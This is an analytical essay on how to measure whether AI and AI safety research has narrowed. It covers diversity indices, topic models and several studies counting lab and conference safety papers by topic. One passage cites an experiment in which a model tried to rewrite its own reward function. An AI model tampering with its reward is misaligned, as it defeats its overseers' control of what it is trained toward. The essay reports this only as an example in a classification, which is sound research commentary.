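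A large sample from one lab can't make up for a small one from another. The approximation in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) has a separate error term for each text, which shrinks only as that text gets longer. Gerlach and colleagues found that when there are many rare categories, as with words in English, the error shrinks more slowly than the sample grows. Measures that give more weight to common categories are less affected, and the version that squares each category's share was the most robust for tracking changes in English over two centuries.

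The standard remedy is rarefaction, which Howard Sanders devised in 1968 to compare samples of animals from the sea floor. The researcher cuts every sample down to the size of the smallest. To compare ninety papers with nine, she draws nine of the ninety at random, counts the topics, and repeats this many times to get an average. There is also an exact formula for the average:

E = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)],

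where N is the number of papers, Nᵢ the number on topic i, n the size of the smaller sample, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the draw misses topic i completely. In the example, the answer is again about seven topics, and the apparent broadening disappears.

The same method works for measuring how similar the labs are, as long as every lab contributes the same number of papers in every period. As a check, researchers can also shuffle the lab names among the papers and recalculate the divergence. If the shuffled papers often give a divergence as large as the original, the original is not evidence that the labs differ.

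Rarefaction makes comparisons fair by throwing information away, and it doesn't recover what the small sample missed. Other methods try to estimate that. One of them, Chao1, uses the number of topics with exactly one paper (f₁) and exactly two (f₂), because rare topics carry nearly all the information about unseen ones. With n papers, it adds

((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

to the number of topics observed. If a lab's nine papers cover seven topics, five of them once and two of them twice, the estimate is about 13. This is meant as a lower bound, and it is much closer to seventeen than seven is. But it depends heavily on the single papers being real. Chiu and Chao deal with DNA surveys, in which reading errors can create false species that appear only once. These inflate the count of species seen once, real and false together, which can reach more than 60% of all the species in a sample. A paper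 filed under the wrong topic would do the same damage to a count of research.

Any score also needs a margin of error, which a method called the bootstrap can provide. The researcher draws forty papers at random from a lab's forty, putting each one back before the next draw, so some papers appear more than once and others not at all. She calculates the score for this new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of results shows how much the score might have changed if the lab had published a slightly different set of papers. To test for convergence, she should do this for the change in divergence between two periods, since that is the quantity in dispute.

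The resampled sets are also biased, because they can lose topics but never gain any. DeDeo and colleagues use this bias to correct the estimate. They assume that the real papers understate the lab's true entropy by as much as the resampled sets understate the entropy of the real papers, and they add that difference to the entropy of the real papers. The method did better than other methods when there were at least as many observations as categories, but it does poorly with fewer. For the lab with nine papers on seven topics, the resampled sets contain about five topics on average, so the same correction to the topic count would add two and give nine, still far short of seventeen. With so few papers, it is more honest to combine several years, use fewer categories, or give no figure.

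Neither rarefaction nor the bootstrap can correct for papers that a lab keeps secret, because both methods treat the published papers as a fair sample of the lab's research. They also count five papers from one big project as five independent pieces of evidence.

### Who draws the categories

Splitting topics more finely raises diversity scores even though the research stays the same. If every topic is split into equal halves, each Hill number doubles, so lab A's early papers go from 2.27 effective topics to 4.55. So scores from studies with different topic schemes can't be compared, and a lab that has 8 effective topics in one study and 4 in another may not have narrowed.

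Finer categories can also raise the divergence between labs, but never lower it. According to DeDeo and colleagues, the divergence on the fine scheme equals the divergence on the coarse one plus the divergence inside each split category, weighted by that category's share. Suppose that lab A's interpretability papers all trace circuits and lab B's all build probes. Splitting interpretability in two then adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, which raises the early divergence from 0.6 to 0.8. The effect could be larger in the later period. If the labs worked on different halves of all four topics, the divergence would be 0 with four categories and 1 with eight, so whether the same papers showed complete convergence or none would depend on the number of categories.

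Rao-Stirling diversity offers some protection against the effects of how categories are divided. If someone splits agent theory into two halves that are practically the same subject, the distance between them is close to zero and the score barely changes. Stirling includes this property in his ten requirements for a good measure, and he found no established index that met them all. But the protection depends on how good the distances are, and whoever draws the categories usually chooses the distances too.

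A scheme can also be out of date. Suppose a lab divides its work equally between agent theory, avoiding side effects, RLHF and robustness in 2018, and by 2026 has replaced the first two with model organisms and capability evaluations. A scheme from 2018 has no place for the new subjects, so if the researcher leaves out papers that don't fit, the lab appears to fall from four topics to two. With a scheme based only on the lab's 2026 work, it appears to rise from two topics to four. With all six subjects in the scheme, the lab has four topics in both years, because it has changed what it studies without becoming broader or narrower.

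It is better to sort papers from all years into one fixed set of categories than to add a category whenever a new subject appears, because each addition raises the maximum possible score. The categories should be based on papers from the whole period and should divide old subjects as finely as new ones. The same people or the same program should sort every paper, preferably without seeing the date or the lab. Some papers will still fit nowhere, so the size of the "other" category should be reported beside the scores. If it grows from 5% to 40%, it probably contains a new field. It also helps to use both a coarse and a fine version of the categories, because if a lab narrows on both, the finding is unlikely to result from how the categories were divided.

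## Topic models, and the test on AI research as a whole

A million abstracts are too many to sort by hand, so anyone measuring the diversity of a whole field has to use software to find or assign the topics first. Each way of doing this can make a field seem to change when it hasn't.

### How software finds topics

Latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, works from word counts. It treats each abstract as if its author had followed a strange procedure. She picks a mix of topics, say 70% interpretability and 30% robustness. For each word, she draws a topic at random from this mix, then draws a word at random from that topic's vocabulary. The chance that the next word is w is

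P(w) = Σ θₖ φₖ(w),

where θₖ is the share of topic k in the abstract and φₖ(w) is the chance of drawing w from topic k's vocabulary.

The software is given only the words and must infer the topics from them. One way is to assign every word to a topic at random, then go through the words repeatedly, reassigning each one and favouring topics that are already common in its abstract and already use that word often. If "circuit" makes up 2% of the interpretability vocabulary and 0.1% of the robustness vocabulary, an occurrence in this abstract has a 98% chance of belonging to interpretability. After many passes, words that tend to occur together end up in the same topic. A person then reads the most typical words in each topic and names the topic.

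LDA ignores word order, and the researcher has to choose the number of topics. It also treats papers as exchangeable, so swapping their authors or dates would make no difference. Researchers often compare groups of papers anyway, which contradicts this assumption. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) point this out in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* and use a structural topic model instead, which lets a topic's share depend on facts about the paper, such as its year.

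Klinger and colleagues, who ran the main test of narrowing in AI research, used another method, topSBM. It links words that occur in the same abstracts, then groups words with similar links, choosing the grouping that gives the shortest complete description of the network. With one big group, the description would have to list nearly every link separately, and with a group for every word, the list of groups would be as long as the data. The method finds the best number of topics between these extremes, so the researcher doesn't have to guess it. topSBM did better than LDA in tests on simulated and real texts, but it still depends on shared words, and it can draw finer distinctions where it has more papers.

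Embeddings depend less on vocabulary. A language model turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. A clustering algorithm then groups abstracts that are close together. K-means, a simple one, starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each abstract to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its abstracts, and repeats until nothing changes. Each abstract ends up in a single cluster, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch jailbreaks has to count as either interpretability or jailbreak research. A bigger problem is that nobody specifies what "similar" means, so two abstracts may be close because they cover the same subject or because they were written in the same year for the same kind of reader.

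Researchers can also write the categories themselves and have a language model apply them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did this for papers on AI safety and AI ethics, using a scale from 1, for papers that never mention the other field, to 4, for papers mainly about it. Readers can criticize a written scheme, and researchers can use the same one for every year. But a language model's mistakes may not be random. According to the *Methodology* page of Arb Research's 2025 review, a language model used to pre-sort the links left systematic gaps, and the team went through the filtered list again by hand. The team had also tried automated clustering, but "it wasn't very good".

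Changes in terminology can easily distort the results of methods that rely on words. Suppose a lab publishes ten papers a year on models that exploit flaws in their reward, and its researchers gradually switch from calling this "reward hacking" to calling it "specification gaming". A word-count model could treat the two names as two topics. The lab's effective number of topics would then rise from 1 to 2 by the middle of the switch and return to 1 by the end. The lab would seem to have broadened, then narrowed, and to have replaced one subject with another, even though it had done the same work throughout.

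The opposite error is merging two subjects that share a word. Arb Research's search for "alignment" also returned papers on sequence indexing, which has nothing to do with AI safety.

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language models" under one label before counting topics at five AI conferences. They note that authors at language conferences tend to label papers by task, while those at machine-learning conferences tend to label them by method. Two labs that favour different conferences could therefore look less alike than they are.

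The work within a topic can also change while the topic's name stays the same. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 25% of popular papers on reinforcement learning mentioned RLHF in mid-2024. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, a newer training method. A count of topics would put all of these papers under reinforcement learning.

### Did AI research narrow?

Klinger and colleagues studied whether the success of deep learning had made AI research less diverse, and whether companies had contributed. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with about 89,000 in four categories, including machine learning, and added papers from other categories that used an unusual number of AI terms.

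topSBM found 750 topics in these abstracts. The team removed 193 of them, mostly stock academic phrases that appeared in more than 10% of papers, along with topics of one or two words that were hard to interpret. Such a rule could also remove a real subject if it became common enough, and a test for dominance needs to include any subject that common.

They then measured balance, Weitzman diversity and Rao-Stirling diversity, each in three ways. For balance, they calculated the Herfindahl index across all appearances of a topic, the same index with each paper counted only under its main topic, and Shannon entropy. For the other two, they treated topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers, and varied how they calculated the distance. One version of Rao-Stirling also counted each paper only under its main topic.

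The diversity of AI research rose after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, as measured by balance and Rao-Stirling diversity. Weitzman diversity, which ignores how common each topic is, rose earlier and more smoothly. One version of it dropped in 2020, though the data for that year stop in August. The graphs put every series on a common scale, so they show when diversity changed but not by how much.

Diversity stopped growing while the number of papers continued to grow very fast. Klinger and colleagues call their findings "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing" and say that diversity has "perhaps even started to decline", but the evidence for a plateau is firmer than the evidence for a decline.

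That growth could distort the result. About 60% of the AI papers date from after 2018, and a topic model trained mostly on recent papers will probably divide recent subjects more finely than old ones. To check, Klinger and colleagues drew 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020 and fitted new topic models to this balanced sample. In a second test they replaced topSBM with LDA on a sample of 50,000 papers, and in a third they widened the definition of AI to include papers connected to the original ones by citations. They ran each test twenty times, with a random number of topics between 200 and 400. Diversity generally rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated or, in some versions, fell. Weitzman diversity sometimes showed a different trend, especially with LDA.

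The choice of algorithm or definition of AI probably didn't cause the plateau. But every test used papers from arXiv, where AI researchers posted little before 2012, so part of the early rise could come from new groups of researchers starting to use the site.

Some evidence also suggests that topics moved closer together. Klinger and colleagues drew a network in which topics are linked if they appear in the same papers. The average number of steps between two topics fell from 5.8 in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020. But the later period had many more papers, so more pairs of topics would have appeared together by chance.

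### Companies and other organisations

Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by drawing equal samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, thirty times for each comparison. Research involving companies was less diverse on all three measures, at every setting. Companies did relatively more work on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware behind deep learning, while academics did relatively more on health, law and ethics. Company and academic research overlap, though, because 60% of the papers involving a company also had an author from a university or other educational institution.

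A group of companies can be narrow because each company is narrow, or because the companies all study the same things. To look at individual organisations, the study fitted a regression to 188 of them, each with at least 75 AI papers, over 2018, 2019 and 2020:

diversity = α + β₁ × company + β₂ × log(papers) + β₃ × year + error.

"Company" is 1 for a company and 0 for any other organisation, so β₁ is the difference in diversity between a company and another organisation that published the same number of papers in the same year. β₃ is the average change per year. Klinger and colleagues ran the regression on all nine versions of the diversity measures, once with and once without a separate baseline for each organisation, which gave 18 sets of results.

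In the published table, every coefficient has at least one star for statistical significance, including one with a t-value of 0.08. A t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and anything between about −2 and 2 is weak evidence of a real effect. The stars must be a mistake, so the t-values are a better guide.

The year coefficient is positive in 15 of the 18 results, but its t-value reaches 2 in only two of them. This is only weak evidence that organisations were broadening. Three years of data, one of them incomplete, would be unlikely to reveal a slow trend.

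The evidence that individual companies are narrower is also mixed. The company coefficient is negative in 15 of the 18 results, and five have t-values below −2. Three of those five come from versions with separate baselines, which are hard to interpret because an organisation's baseline already includes any effect of being a company. Of the nine results without separate baselines, only two have t-values below −2. The equal samples are therefore better evidence about companies as a group than the regression is about a typical company. Companies may overlap with one another more than universities do, which would make the group narrow even if its members weren't, but the study didn't test this.

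Size and prestige may also matter. After adjustment for the number of papers, the least diverse organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide.

The field's diversity could have stagnated even if individual organisations really were broadening their research. Klinger and colleagues suggest that organisations may have taken up the same topics, as the invented labs A and B did, or that the less diverse organisations may have produced a growing share of the papers. They also concede that some diversity may have little value, for example if academics stick to old methods because they lack the skills or computers for new ones.

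### Later evidence

Zhou and colleagues studied 494,311 AI papers published in journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 and sorted them into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics are equally common and close to 1 if one topic accounts for nearly all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. They describe this as consistent with the earlier finding of narrowing, but the two studies' results differ for 2012 to 2017, when Klinger and colleagues found topics becoming more balanced. The difference may come from the sources. Journals and conferences covered a wide range of AI research long before arXiv did, so Zhou and colleagues' data are probably better for dating the change. If so, AI research began to concentrate about five years before the plateau on arXiv.

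In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the average distance between pairs of papers instead of using topics. Their data were 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, though the trend has slowed slightly since 2021. The researchers attribute the growing similarity to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

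Their results for medicine and biology show that stock phrases can distort such measures. Papers in these fields seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but much of the change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions. The share of computer science papers that follow the same seven-section outline rose from 1% to 19%, so format may also explain some of their growing similarity.

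Du and colleagues conclude the opposite, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". They had a language model label 13,388 popular papers from May 2023 to April 2026 in its own words, and found that the entropy of the labels stayed at about 7.9 bits, equivalent to roughly 240 equally common topics. But steady entropy is weak evidence of broadening, especially since the monthly sample grew from 259 papers to a peak of 923, which should have raised the entropy on its own. The labels also counted "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" as different topics. After the researchers merged such variants, five topics covered 56% of the papers. The sample also contains only the 2–3% of arXiv papers that users of one website picked out. Those users gave about twice as many votes to the papers with the most unusual combinations of topics, so the sample may exaggerate the field's variety.

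Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025, nearly a fifth of all papers at the five conferences. They didn't calculate a diversity score.

Other researchers have also found that companies work on a narrower range of subjects. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) reports that academics covered a wider range of AI topics, including theoretical foundations. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found academic papers more diverse than company papers in each of the AI fields he tested, and says that mixed teams seem to choose questions closer to those that companies choose. The gap may be closing. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared language processing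 papers from 2000 to 2022, partly by the specific methods, tools and datasets they mention, and found that academic and company research had become more alike.

### From AI research to alignment research

The critics' claim about safety teams is more plausible if companies as a group study a narrower range of subjects than universities and favour those close to their products, because safety teams work for the same companies and may face the same pressures. But Klinger and colleagues' results can't show whether safety teams responded in the same way.

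The study's data end in August 2020, before Anthropic existed. They include DeepMind and OpenAI, whose papers the team identified from the companies' websites because one database had filed DeepMind's under Google and another had left OpenAI out. But the study covers everything these companies published on AI, and alignment was such a small part of the field that alignment researchers could have doubled or halved their range of topics without visibly changing the overall score.

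Some safety research also doesn't fit the pattern of companies avoiding subjects without an obvious product. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model, are a central subject of robustness research, and companies gave them a larger share of their papers than academics did.

The same analysis wouldn't work well on the labs' alignment papers. A team that publishes a few dozen papers a year has too few to cover hundreds of topics, and a model trained on all AI research might group RLHF and debate under reinforcement learning. The topics would have to come from alignment writing.

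In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) mapped alignment papers and posts by turning them into embeddings and sorting them into five clusters with k-means. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging in parallel, which is some evidence against narrowing up to 2022. But they say the number of clusters was partly a matter of judgement, and that similar texts don't necessarily share a method or an agenda. A text's place on the map also depended on its date and where it appeared. The number of arXiv papers seemed to decline only because the collection was incomplete. Five clusters are also too few to distinguish labs that work on different parts of the same subfield.

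Choosing the texts is difficult too. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their safety collection from an existing set of peer-reviewed papers and the work of 35 prominent labs and researchers. Selecting for prominence tends to leave out the researchers who differ most from the prominent ones, which could make the field look more uniform than it is.

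## What counts of the labs' safety papers show

To sort the labs' safety papers by topic, researchers first have to decide which papers belong to a lab and which are about safety. They have made these decisions differently, which explains some of the disagreement between their results.

### What gets counted

A lab's count of safety papers can more than double depending on how papers are credited. Suppose a university student leads a project, and a Google DeepMind researcher advises her and is listed as the last author. The paper counts only for the university if credit goes to the first author's institution, but it also counts for Google DeepMind if credit goes to every organisation with an author on it. Some researchers split the credit instead, so a lab with one of four authors gets a quarter of a paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which classifies papers from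 three big machine-learning conferences, lists 42 safety papers that Google DeepMind led and 107 with at least one author from the lab.

Crediting a paper to every lab with an author on it also makes labs look more alike, because a paper by Anthropic and OpenAI researchers adds to both labs' totals for the same topic. Crediting only the first author's lab avoids this but leaves out much of lab researchers' work with outsiders.

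The counts also depend on where researchers look for papers. Papers accepted at conferences have all met the same standard, whichever lab they came from, but counting only those leaves out workshop papers, reports, blog posts and anything a lab never submits. The labs' own websites list more, but each lab decides for itself what to call a paper. In an online discussion of their study, Delaney and colleagues said that they deferred to each company's definition, so they included an informal research update that Anthropic listed as a paper, even though Google DeepMind may use a stricter standard.

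Citations are another way to find papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its creator then collected papers that cited at least three of these and had a language model pick out the ones about safety, for a total of nearly 4,000. Researchers with unusual approaches are less likely to cite three papers from the starting list, so this method tends to miss the work that a test for monoculture must include.

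Which organisations produce the most safety research depends on how safety is defined. Under the broad definition in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the biggest producers are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In the conference classification, which covers research on the risks of highly capable models, the organisations that led the most papers were MATS (a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors), the Canadian institute Mila and Google DeepMind.

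Researchers also disagree about whether motive should determine which papers count as safety research. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* is a 2020 collection of research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. In the discussion of the database, one person wanted to exclude papers that somebody would have written even without concern about such AI. Another replied that this would exclude most of the DeepMind papers in the collection.

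Labs' published papers aren't a random sample of their work either. Delaney and colleagues point out that robustness research is especially likely to stay secret, because a paper about a lab's defences could help people get around them. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish. Published papers therefore probably understate the labs' work on robustness and overstate their work on interpretability.

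Publication policies can also change. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, and the paper cites a Financial Times report that the lab was slowing the release of research to keep its competitive edge. If a lab holds back some subjects more than others, its research will appear to narrow even when its researchers still work on the same subjects as before.

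### Eighty papers from three labs

The most direct count of the three labs' work is by Delaney and colleagues, who covered January 2022 to July 2024. They went through the labs' websites, then searched arXiv for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They looked for research that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, so they left out work on fixing models already in use. They assigned each paper to whichever of 11 categories fit it best.

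The first version of the study by Delaney and colleagues covered 61 papers. The corrected version covers 80, because an error in the code had excluded relevant arXiv papers. The study's web page still shows the old total. The correction also reduced the number of empty categories from three to two, so diversity measured by counting topics would have risen from eight to nine.

| Category | Papers |
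|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The research is concentrated in a few topics, although none has a majority. Of the 80 papers, 50 are about human feedback or interpretability, and 69 fall into the four largest categories. The papers are as diverse as a set split evenly among 4.2 topics by the inverse Herfindahl index, or 5.5 by the exponential of entropy.

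If the 80 papers were a random sample of the labs' work, the margin of error around the score of 4.2 would run from roughly 3.4 to 5.5. A score for another period would have to differ by well over a point to be good evidence of a change. Delaney and colleagues studied only one period, so their count can't show whether the labs' research narrowed.

Delaney and colleagues' count offers a little evidence about how much the labs differ. They write that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers. Their table has 19, so the 17 is probably left over from the uncorrected version, but Anthropic wrote most of them in either case and seems to specialise in interpretability.

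However, someone who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research commented that the dataset missed about half of it. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers had none of their search terms in the title and no link from the company's website. Such gaps may make the dataset too incomplete to compare the labs, even if it is good enough to measure their combined diversity. Suppose the five interpretability papers not by Anthropic were all from Google DeepMind, and the true number was ten. Anthropic's share of interpretability papers would then be 55% rather than 71%, and the labs would look considerably more alike, but the score for the three labs together would only fall from 4.2 to 4.1.

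The smallest categories are the least reliable. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, but DeepMind had published papers about how AI systems interact in general, and a more generous reader might have counted some. Under power-seeking, they describe an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, and they note the overlap with model organisms. Moving one paper from power-seeking to model organisms would double the total for model organisms.

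Eighty papers in 31 months is only about ten per lab per year, which is too few for a year-by-year test of convergence.

### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues covered a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025, and a much wider range of research. They collected papers on generative AI from five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to select papers on "safety and reliability", which includes bias, privacy and policy. This left 383 company papers and 795 university papers, or 255 and 438 after they split the credit among authors. Finally, they used a language model to sort the papers into eight categories.

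The companies increasingly concentrated their research on two categories, alignment and testing, while their attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues say only university researchers now give attention to ethics and bias. They also searched for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance and misinformation, and found them in 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'.

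Of all the counts, this one comes closest to showing that company safety research has narrowed. But critics of the labs' alignment research aren't complaining about a loss of work on bias, and a company could stop studying bias without dropping any of its approaches to alignment.

The categories are also broad. "Alignment" covers RLHF, deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, and critics might want the labs to study the last three more. If a lab went from publishing only on RLHF to publishing on all four, its range would have grown, but the change would appear in Strauss and colleagues' categories only as more alignment research. "Testing and evaluation" includes both ordinary performance benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities.

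The way papers were selected for the collection is a bigger problem for the critics' question. Apart from research taken directly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, a paper had to mention language models, GPT, transformers or something similar in its title or abstract. A proof about ideal agents or an experiment on teaching a simulated robot to explore safely usually wouldn't qualify. If DeepMind had dropped ten such projects after 2020 and started ten on language models, the collection would show ten new papers and no losses.

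It also treats all of Google as Google DeepMind, leaves out system cards, and takes papers from different sources for different companies. Strauss and colleagues mention that an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, on using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions, seems to be missing.

### Two counts of conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify each paper into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics, and general capabilities. It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subdomains.

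| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

More than 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so totals for the whole period mostly describe the last three years.

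*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including conferences on language processing and ethics. It examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, close to the rise in the other count. The two counts are not fully independent, because they share three conferences, use similar definitions, and both relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort the papers. However, Silva and Oduro also checked a sample with a model from another family, and the decisions on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research matched 98% of the time.

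| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
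| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 |
| Auditing | no such category | 13 |

The two counts conflict on how the mix of subjects has changed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, as more researchers turned to attacking and constraining language models.

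The most likely explanation is how Silva and Oduro classified research on image classifiers. They count robustness as safety when it concerns language models or agents, but count the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability. Before chatbots became popular, a lot of robustness research was about fooling image classifiers. Leaving it out removes many early robustness papers and gives interpretability a larger share of what remains. The early sample is also small. They had 34 safety papers for 2020, so 56% is only 19 papers. Whether the counts show safety researchers moving towards interpretability or away from it therefore depends on which papers count as safety research.

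These trends are also weak evidence about the labs. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the papers at the three conferences, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total, and fewer if any paper had authors from more than one lab. The rest came from elsewhere, so the overall mix of topics could change without any change at the labs.

The write-up doesn't break down each lab's topics by year, but the project has published its data, so somebody could. That breakdown might be useful for the years since 2024, but it couldn't provide a baseline from the late 2010s. Across all organisations, the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers in 2019 and 114 from 2019 to 2022.

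Some of the lab work that Arb Research lists is also nearly absent from these conferences, which accepted five papers mainly about model organisms in eight years. Silva and Oduro found that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk made up only 1.3% of safety papers, and they argue that researchers rarely study the catastrophes that supposedly motivate the field. Their argument may hold for conference papers, but both collections leave out workshops, preprints and company reports, including system cards.

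Silva and Oduro's most useful evidence about monoculture is about methods rather than topics. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, meaning scores that a program calculates. About 1% included a study of people, 0.8% used evidence from systems in use, and 0.4% involved an audit. Among ethics papers, 69% used automated metrics, 11% studied people, about 5% used evidence from systems in use, and about 5% involved an audit. If automated tests share a weakness, such as failing to reflect how people behave when they really need a model's help, few safety researchers are collecting evidence that would reveal it.

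However, "automated metrics" is a broad label. It could cover both counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests and measuring how well a probe detects lies, and these can fail for completely different reasons. Silva and Oduro also worked from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a small study of people that appears only in the body of a paper. And since the labs account for a small part of conference research, their methods could be more or less varied than those in conference papers overall.

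### Why the scores can't be compared

The effective number of topics, measured by the inverse Herfindahl index, is 6.1 for the 2,328 papers at the three conferences and 4.2 for the labs' 80 papers. The categories alone could account for the whole gap, so it doesn't show that the labs' research is about a third less diverse than everyone else's.

The conference classification separates alignment training from scalable oversight, while Delaney and colleagues combine them as "enhancing human feedback". If the 31 papers in that combined category had split evenly between the two subdomains, the labs would also have scored 6.1. An uneven split would have raised the score by less.

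Silva and Oduro also sorted their 19 subdomains into seven larger groups, which shows the same effect with real categories. The papers have 4.9 effective topics when counted by subdomain and 4.1 when counted by group.

| Papers | Categories | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues' 80 lab papers | 11 | 4.2 |
| The same, with human feedback split evenly in two | 12 | 6.1 |
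| Three conferences, 2,328 papers | 17 | 6.1 |
| Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers | 19 | 4.9 |
| The same, in larger groups | 7 | 4.1 |

Dividing each score by the number of categories doesn't make the scores comparable, because the result depends on whether empty categories are counted. The division gives 38% for the labs and 36% for the conferences, which would make the labs slightly more diverse. But two of Delaney and colleagues' 11 categories contain no papers, and leaving those two out would raise the labs' figure to 46% for the same set of papers.

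The samples also come from different periods. Delaney and colleagues' sample ends in July 2024, while three-quarters of the conference papers are from 2025 and 2026. A fair comparison would use the same scheme to classify labs' and outsiders' papers from the same years.

A few large subjects can be roughly compared. Alignment training and scalable oversight together make up 27% of the conference papers, while human feedback makes up 39% of the labs' papers. Interpretability makes up 28% of the conference papers and 24% of the labs'. Evaluations make up 2% and 11%, although Delaney and colleagues' category is wider because it also includes tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm. The labs seem to devote a larger share of their papers to human feedback and evaluations, which makes sense for companies that train and release models. This difference also suggests that the labs and outside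 researchers don't simply copy each other's priorities, though some of it could come from the dates covered and the categories used.

### How far back the counts go

The critics compare today's labs with those of the late 2010s. Early reviews of safety research cover that period, but they describe the whole field, not the labs alone. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas. Research had grown significantly since 2015, and interpretability, grouped with other work on making AI explainable, contributed most to the growth. Value alignment was growing quickly from a small base, while reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) were only emerging.

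Most of these papers had little to do with the labs. Decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common techniques, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. So the map shows that interpretability in this broad sense was already popular in 2019, but it doesn't show that the labs favoured it.

Juric and colleagues also warn that much of the interesting research appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work. If a count from 2019 missed much of agent foundations, this kind of theory could have declined, as some claim, even if a later count showed it holding steady or growing.

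Acharya (2022) co-wrote *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It maps research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which appeared in eight clusters of related papers. The map helps show how these three areas developed, but it can't show whether other subjects disappeared, because the researchers chose the three in advance.

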